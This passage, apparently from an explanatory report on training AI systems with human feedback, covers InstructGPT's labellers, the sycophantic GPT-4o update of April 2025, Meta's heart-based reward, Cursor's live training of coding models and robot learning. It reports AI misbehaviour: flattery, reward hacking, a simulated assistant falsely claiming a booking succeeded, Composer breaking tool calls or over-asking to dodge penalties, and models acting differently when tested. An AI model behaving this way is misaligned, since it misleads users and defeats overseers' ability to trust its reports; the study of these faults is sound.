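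Developers also use comparisons to evaluate writing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, on 527 requests for reports in Chinese, its model won 66% of comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 31%. These results are for finished models and don't show how either was trained.

### Whose preferences?

A common criticism of this approach is that labellers' preferences can differ from users' interests. InstructGPT's labellers had to guess what a user wanted from the prompt alone, without knowing what the answer was for. The researchers stopped asking them whether an answer was potentially harmful, because this required too much speculation about how it would be used. The labellers were also mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

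Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They add that their own preferences influenced the training through the instructions, and that even paying customers may not represent the people who use their products. For example, a company might want an assistant that keeps people on its site as long as possible, which visitors may not want.

In reply, the researchers note that labellers who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. In another test, they divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the excluded group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, only about 3 points lower than for the groups they were trained on.

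This is good evidence that InstructGPT did not just learn the quirks of its 40 original labellers. But the new labellers came from the same contracting firms and also judged answers to other people's requests. Their agreement is weak evidence of what a nurse or a tax adviser who has to act on the answer would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim only that the method can fit a model to a particular group of people. They suggest giving more weight to the labels of the people a text affects most, or training models that can adapt to different groups.

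Hiring professionals, as OpenAI did for Astra, helps when labellers lack the knowledge to judge an answer. But developers can't learn from those professionals what a particular user wanted. Users know that better than any labeller, although they may also reward an assistant for agreeing with them.

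## Users' ratings as reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, in which an assistant endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

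### Training, checks and launch

OpenAI trains each update of GPT-4o in the same order as InstructGPT, imitation first and then reinforcement learning, but uses several reward signals. These signals, each with a weight, measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Engineers often test many small changes to this process separately and then combine them in one model.

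The April update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and newer data. One of them was the additional reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI then reviewed the model in four ways:

- **Offline evaluations** tested it on fixed sets of tasks, such as maths, coding and chat. The results generally looked good.
- **Hands-on testing** had experienced staff talk to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
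- **Safety evaluations** looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks.
- **An A/B test** gave the new model to a small number of users. OpenAI uses such tests to compare models on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model that had done well in automated evaluations and A/B tests because a few testers had a vague feeling that something was wrong with it. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in a blog post that shares the title of OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers.

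The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked because, unlike the testers' impressions, it depended on users' ratings. Engineers had trained the model to earn good ratings, so it was likely to earn them in a test whether or not its answers had improved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This reduced the harm quickly without retraining. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

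OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighted the reward signals or what the primary signal measured, and it doesn't report an experiment that removed one change at a time.

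OpenAI's accounts also leave it unclear how new the use of ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says OpenAI's models already learned from thumbs ratings, but the longer one says the update added a reward based on them. Both can be true if earlier training used the ratings in some other way.

### How a change in weights can favour flattery

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The total reward is the weighted sum of two scores:

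| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Neither answer has changed, and the primary signal still scores the honest one higher. But if user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer earns 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer earns more once w exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

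Testing changes separately can miss this. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.05. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone (0.70 to 0.675), but the flattering answer scores higher with both (0.69 to 0.68).

How much the model's behaviour shifts depends on how strongly engineers train it. Suppose the model initially gives each answer half the time, and training includes InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.1, the best policy flatters 35% of the time under the old weights and 69% under the new ones. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.02, the figures are 5% and 98%.

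Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, let p be the probability that the starting model agrees. The best policy under the penalty changes this probability by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that agree, $m_0$ is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When training is weak, this simply means that agreeing answers earn a higher average reward. When training is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can dominate $m_1$, so sycophancy can increase even if corrections score better on average.

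The change is small when the starting model almost never agrees, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. In the business-plan example, a model that flattered 1% of the time would do so about 2% of the time after training with the new weights and β = 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average score. They also generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

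They propose reducing the reward for agreeing with false beliefs by just enough that training doesn't make such agreement more common. In the business-plan example, the reduction would be 0.08 points. Agreement is hard to detect reliably because an answer can endorse a belief by omission, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Meta has published a controlled test of a reward based on user ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed. Each reward had its own set of prompts, unlike in the invented example, so the weights determined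 how much each kind of training counted.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The first and last columns of results come from the chatbot's behaviour, and the helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained for hearts.

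The increase in goodbyes is reward hacking. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, so answers in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

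Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but they found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers and sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom reward them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, however, its scores predicted the rate at which users gave hearts very well (correlation 0.95). Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it to screen new models only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

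### Do people reward agreement?

Much of the evidence comes from people choosing between two answers rather than from thumbs ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

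Sharma and colleagues then studied 266 misconceptions, using the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections offered so little. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who did not hold the misconceptions themselves, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

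The results for personal advice are also mixed. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three other datasets. In the table, the gap is the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

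| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims. The worrying result is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, because its judges are actual users, as with ChatGPT's thumbs. This result fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards, because they share the mistakes in those prompts. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture.

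Some evidence also suggests that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, applied three sycophancy tests to three families of open models at each stage of training. Models that had only been trained to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

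These results make it unlikely that a developer can remove sycophancy just by fixing the preference data. They are weaker evidence about the April update, because Yang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and did not test the effect of adding a reward from users' ratings. GPT-4o may well have been somewhat sycophantic already, but that doesn't explain why it suddenly became more sycophantic.

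Filtering out flattering examples may not be enough either. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model learned sycophancy from preference data with no overt examples of it. In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

Using a model as the judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model with grading rubrics that emphasised them. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when trained with rubrics that played these values down.

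### Who rates, and when

OpenAI finds ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But few users give them. At Meta, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and the hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. A reward model trained on them learns mostly from the people who give hearts and the topics that receive them, but engineers apply it to everyone.

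A user rates an answer based on what she knows at the time. If she asks whether to leave her job, she can tell immediately whether the reply was encouraging, but she may not learn for months whether the advice was good. A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether she would have preferred a different answer, because she saw only one.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over decisions that should reflect their own values. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to these conversations, and also to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't really their own, and those conversations often contained signs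 of regret.

Users can give a low rating to a harm they notice, but someone who has just come to believe something false has no reason to complain. The study is limited because the raters chose to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. In a separate test with artificial prompts, Anthropic's reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

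In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who can be misled. Other language models simulated the users. In one task, an assistant tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

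In a therapy setting with simulated users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use when this pleased them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss this, and standard sycophancy tests often did. Williams and colleagues had designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the results don't show how many real users would do the same.

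### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. In some cases, it planned to let volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers can explain what is wrong with a response, which a thumbs-down doesn't show, but they too are self-selected.

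In its shorter account, OpenAI also promised to revise how it uses feedback in training, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This addresses the problem of ratings given too early, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from individual answers. Measuring long-term satisfaction also won't reveal false beliefs that users never discover.

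Memory may need separate checks. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a test of 14 models, where adding a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A release test that uses only fresh conversations would miss this effect.

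OpenAI published both accounts within a week of starting the rollback, so they describe its plans and cannot show whether the new checks worked.

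## Users' actions as reward: Cursor's coding agent

Few ChatGPT users press a thumbs button, but everyone who accepts code from an AI tool later keeps, changes or deletes it. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, uses these reactions as reward. It did this first for Tab, which suggests the developer's next edit, and then for Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and changing code. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor has since become Grok Build (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

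### When Tab should stay silent

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and she presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day by September 2025. Wrong suggestions break the developer's concentration, and sometimes even a perfect model could not know what she will type next, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

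Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

If a developer has just renamed a variable on three lines, she may be 90% likely to want the same change on the fourth, and suggesting it earns 0.65 on average. In an empty file the chance might be 5%, and a suggestion would lose 0.20 on average, so the policy does better by suggesting nothing. The size of the penalty sets the threshold for making a suggestion. With rewards of 1 and −1, the policy would need a 50% chance of acceptance, and with no penalty it would always suggest something. Cursor's actual rule also depends on the length of the suggestion and the option of jumping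 elsewhere in the code.

GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model in 2022 to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changes the model that writes the suggestions, using a *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = E_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

J is the average reward, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and R is the reward for action a in situation s. As in COACH, a positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The average covers only the current model's actions, so users' reactions to an earlier version give the wrong average.

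In a hypothetical case, a model suggests about ten lines of code at a time, and developers accept its shorter suggestions more often. One update shortens the suggestions to eight lines, and engineers can learn from new reactions whether that helped. If they kept updating on the old logs instead, the suggestions would keep shrinking past the length developers like best, because the logs contain no reactions to two-line suggestions. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

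The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative and developers made the same number of requests, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but were interrupted less often. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 75 to 54 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

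### What acceptance measures

Acceptance depends on more than code quality. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), waiting before showing a suggestion raised the acceptance rate from 4.89% to 15.43%. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) finds in industrial data that accepted and rejected suggestions also differ by the developer's habits and the project.

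An assistant can have a higher acceptance rate but fewer accepted suggestions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) compared two assistants in a double-blind study of 18 people. The more selective assistant had a higher acceptance rate (8.08% versus 6.18%) but made fewer suggestions per person (about 208 versus 333). That works out to roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person, compared with 21 for the other assistant.

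*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the open-source project RLinf, rebuilt Cursor's method for another editor. The software counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer does not press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit, so a developer who stops to think gives the same signal as one who dislikes the code. RLinf had too few users to train on, so a language model scored the suggestions instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the score of a model from the same family about 20 times its size. But the language model's scores were both the reward and the test, so the result shows that the training system works but provides little evidence about learning from developers.

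Tencent has trained a deployed product on its users' finished code. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe how its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, learns:

1. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the software notes the code before and after the cursor.
2. It records whatever accumulates between those two blocks until the developer moves to another file or changes the blocks themselves.
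3. A language model cuts the result down to a single step, and checks remove faulty code and private data.
4. Engineers train the assistant to produce that code from the original context.

This is imitation learning without a reward. A developer's finished code shows what she wanted, while a rejection in Tab shows only that she did not want the suggestion. Over five months of changes to this process, the acceptance rate among Tencent's developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it was 37.6% for the new model and 25.0% for the model trained without such data. Dong and colleagues don't say whether they assigned users to the models at random.

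They also had to limit the examples in which the right answer was to write nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best, and too many empty ones made the model "lazy". They concede that the code a developer leaves behind may be a quick compromise, in which case the assistant learns to produce compromises.

### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor normally trains Composer in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce a developer's computer well, but not the way a developer gives vague instructions and changes her mind. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast, Cursor's Federico Cassano gives another reason to use live data. He says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in the simulated one.

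In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a training cycle that uses real sessions:

1. Cursor serves the current *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, to users.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, over billions of tokens of use.
3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
4. Engineers use the rewards to update all the model's weights.
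5. They run the new version on a set of tests to catch anything that has got worse.
6. If the results are good, they release it, and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so all or almost all of the data come from the model being trained. Old data would cause the same overshooting as in the Tab example. Composer's reward is also noisy, since a user may delete good code when her plans change, so Cursor needs large batches of reactions to see any progress. Few companies have enough users to collect that many reactions in a few hours.

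The tests in step 5 include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from Cursor's own engineers' sessions. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that Cursor also needs live experiments because some output passes an automated grader but works badly for the developer. The release check can miss those faults, and users then encounter them before the next cycle can correct them.

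Cursor has not published the reward itself. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* gives the closest description, explaining how the company judges changes to the software around its models. Cursor measures what fraction of the agent's code remains in the user's project after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's replies. Pasting in an error message counts against the agent, while moving on to the next feature counts as strong evidence of success.

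### Gains of two or three per cent

Cursor A/B tested the live training of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent's response time fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, margins of error, starting rates or how many cycles the gains took. It is also unclear whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. If users previously kept 80% of edits, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise this to 81.8%. Distinguishing that difference from chance takes roughly 3,600 independent edits in each group. Cursor could collect that many quickly, so chance is not the most likely problem with these figures.

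The larger doubt is what these results measure. Cursor probably trained Composer on signals similar to those it later used for testing, as OpenAI did with users' ratings of GPT-4o. An outside test could show whether the code users kept was also better, but nobody seems to have published one for the live training step. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes its CursorBench results from Cursor's own leaderboard. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives outside measurements of a later model, Composer 2.5, but they are of the finished product, so they can't isolate the effect of live training.

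The role of live training in the later models is also unclear. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes reinforcement learning in realistic simulated sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes harder artificial tasks and a new kind of written feedback, but does not mention training on live use.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor has published two faults in Composer's reward. In both, the agent could escape a penalty by not attempting the work.

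Composer acts through *tool calls*, which are structured commands such as reading a file or running a program. Cursor at first threw away every example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This can happen with a policy gradient because genuine attempts at a hard task usually fail, and each failure makes such attempts less likely. Broken calls are left out of the training data, so training doesn't reduce their probability and their share grows. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

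The other fault was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

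Suppose the reward is 1 for a kept edit, −1 for a deleted edit and 0 for a question. Editing then has a higher expected reward than asking only if the user is more than 50% likely to keep the edit. Changing the reward for a question to −0.2 lowers this threshold to 40%. Cursor has not published its actual fix, but any fix has to set a penalty of this kind. If the penalty is too large, the agent will guess when it should ask. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but its designers chose the threshold on purpose.

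The average reward would not have revealed either fault, because both behaviours kept it from falling. The share of responses with edits measures what the agent does, so it revealed the problem without anyone having to judge the code. Engineers who train on user signals need several measures like this outside the reward, such as how often the agent edits, asks questions or makes invalid calls.

### Do users expose cheating?

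Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can learn to exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores users' reactions. But they argue that hacking is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want working software and object when they don't get it, so each attempted hack helps Cursor find a flaw to fix.

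The published faults only partly support this. Users may well have complained when Composer broke its own tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Monitoring revealed the drop in editing. Cheating can also be detected in simulated training. In one kind of artificial task for Composer 2.5, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model then has to rebuild it. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and Cursor detected this with automated monitoring tools.

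The argument is strongest for faults that appear quickly. Code that crashes brings the user back with an error message within minutes, a check that advice from a chatbot rarely gets. It is weakest when users keep code that they have not read. Suppose a program has to add up sales records, some of them damaged. One edit stops and reports a damaged record, and another silently skips it, so the program runs but the total is wrong. The invented figures below show how often users keep each edit:

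| Edit | Users who only run the program | Users who read the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports damaged records | 80% | 80% |
| Skips them silently | 95% | 40% |

If a fraction r of users read the change, the share of all users who keep the silent edit is 0.95 − 0.55r. When r is below 27%, that share exceeds 80%, and training would favour the wrong edit.

Reading users' replies would not correct this. A user who has not noticed the wrong total moves on to her next feature, which Heule and Katz count as success. Checking later whether the code is still there helps only if someone finds the mistake before the last check. If she finds it after a week, Cursor could already have released more than 30 newer checkpoints. Short release cycles keep the data on-policy, but they bias the reward towards users' immediate reactions.

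Cursor has not reported how much of the kept code its users read. Its heaviest users may read the least per edit. Cursor found that the most active 10% of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of token use and differed most from other users in how many agents they ran at once. Unless Cursor corrects for their heavier use, their reactions will also dominate the reward.

Cursor could settle much of the question by having experienced programmers review a random sample of the edits users kept and comparing the rate of serious faults before and after several cycles of live training. If users keep more edits and the fault rate does not rise, the audit would support the claim.

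Live training also requires the company to process its customers' code, which may be secret. Dong and colleagues say that data from live sessions must be rigorously anonymised. Confidential data can also be at risk outside coding tools. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that the investigation took place during the development of Grok Bot, a personal assistant.

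### Longer tasks, rarer feedback

Most Composer sessions are short, and users react to each suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and users to return every few hours or less often. Jain predicted in March 2026 that the vast majority of development work would move to such agents within a year.

Feedback will then be rarer, but Jackson and colleagues say it will be clearer because the user judges a complete result. If an agent moves an application to a new database, the user can't judge much from the first edit but can check at the end whether the application works with the new database. A reward for the whole result also doesn't punish a necessary step that looks wrong on its own.

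However, one judgement may cover hundreds of thousands of tokens. If 49 edits were sound and one broke the application, a single negative reward makes all 50 less likely. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point of the mistake. For example, when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, engineers insert a hint that lists the available tools. For that turn only, they train the model to give the same probabilities without the hint as it gives with it. This works for mistakes that Cursor can already recognise and describe, but a user's complaint that the application is slow doesn't show which edit needs a hint.

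Longer tasks also fit badly into a five-hour cycle. If an agent works for four hours and the user looks at the result the next morning, Cursor may already have replaced the model several times. The company can either wait for her reaction and update less often, or train on data that are no longer on-policy. Dong and colleagues foresee a similar difficulty for projects that last days or weeks, where it becomes hard to tell which of the agent's proposals led to the final code.

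## Corrections and outcome labels for working robots

A robot packing a phone into its box takes about 3,500 time steps over two to three minutes. Anyone can then see whether the box is properly packed, but this one outcome label has to cover all 3,500 steps, just as a single complaint may cover 50 edits by a coding agent. An operator who takes over can correct the step that went wrong, but she has to watch the robot and be able to do the task by remote control.

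Three systems from 2024 to 2026 combine labels and takeovers in different proportions. In HIL-SERL, an operator demonstrates the task and corrects the robot until it no longer needs correction. RECAP uses takeovers to correct large mistakes and outcome labels to refine smaller details. In a study with up to 96 robots, people stopped supplying actions once the robots were fairly competent.

### Practising with an operator at the controls

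Human-gated DAgger copies what people do when they take over, whether or not it works. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, also told the learner whether the task succeeded. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains one or two robot arms on a real task:

1. An operator steers the robot to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. A network called a classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images. During practice it gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
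2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. If it gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse and then hands control back.
4. Meanwhile, the learning algorithm improves the policy using stored steps and regularly sends the robot a new version.

The software stores these steps in two buffers. The demo buffer holds the demonstrations and the operator's actions during takeovers. The RL buffer holds everything that happens in practice, including the takeovers. Half of every training batch comes from each buffer, so human actions keep their influence as practice data accumulate. If the demo buffer holds 4,500 steps and the RL buffer 50,000, the algorithm uses each demonstration step about 11 times as often as a step the robot took by itself, and each takeover step, which is in both buffers, about 12 times as often.

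Many of these steps come from a person or from an older version of the policy. The algorithm can use them because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the discounted reward that follows action a in state s, by moving each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. A clumsy takeover does less harm than in human-gated DAgger, because the policy can drop the operator's action once it finds one with a higher estimate.

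Discounting also favours speed. HIL-SERL took an average of 4.8 seconds to insert a memory card into a computer, and human-gated DAgger took 8.3 seconds. If a robot acts ten times a second and γ is 0.99, success after those times is worth 0.62 and 0.43, respectively, at the start of the attempt.

Luo and colleagues compared human-gated DAgger with HIL-SERL on ten tasks. They gave both methods the same number of practice runs and aimed for a similar number of takeovers per run. The table shows six of the tasks, with human-gated DAgger's results first in each pair.

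| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success rate | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% / 100% | 8.3 s / 4.8 s |
| Picking up a USB connector and plugging it in | 2.5 hours | 26% / 100% | 13.4 s / 6.7 s |
| Pressing a USB cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% / 100% | 7.2 s / 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% / 100% | 20.3 s / 8.8 s |
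| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% / 100% | 16.1 s / 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% / 100% | 9.1 s / 7.2 s |

Across all ten tasks, human-gated DAgger averaged 54% success and 10.2 seconds per attempt, while HIL-SERL averaged 100% and 5.6 seconds. Luo and colleagues report slightly different averages for human-gated DAgger (49.7% and 9.6 seconds) because they include two tasks on which the comparison policy only copied demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

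The share of time steps under the operator's control fell to zero as HIL-SERL trained, but it did not decline consistently under human-gated DAgger. Separate evaluation trials confirmed that the share fell because the policies improved, and not just because the operator became less quick to intervene.

Luo and colleagues also tested how much the takeovers contributed by replacing them with extra demonstrations, for a total of 200. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard panel, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Takeovers seem to matter most when a robot has to keep correcting small errors in alignment. In another task, the robot used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower, which happened too fast for live correction to be practical. It started from 30 demonstrations and reached 100% success after 75 minutes of practice without takeovers.

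Luo and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. If an operator repeatedly takes over for long stretches and finishes the task herself, the algorithm overestimates how promising the earlier states were, because they led to rewards the robot could not have earned alone.

HIL-SERL's perfect scores may not carry over to similar tasks. It clipped a USB cable into place every time in tests by Luo and colleagues, but it failed on cable tasks in tests of Res-HIL, a method from September 2026.

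### Turning one label into many

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, instead started from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "make me an espresso", and outputs movements. Their company, Physical Intelligence, had trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robot. Their method, RECAP, first trains this model on demonstrations of a particular task and then improves it in rounds:

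1. The robot attempts the task many times. An expert watches some of the attempts and can take over.
2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Engineers use all the attempts so far to train a *value function*, a network that judges from the camera images how well an attempt is going.
4. They use the value function to mark each action as good or bad, and train the policy on the actions together with these marks.

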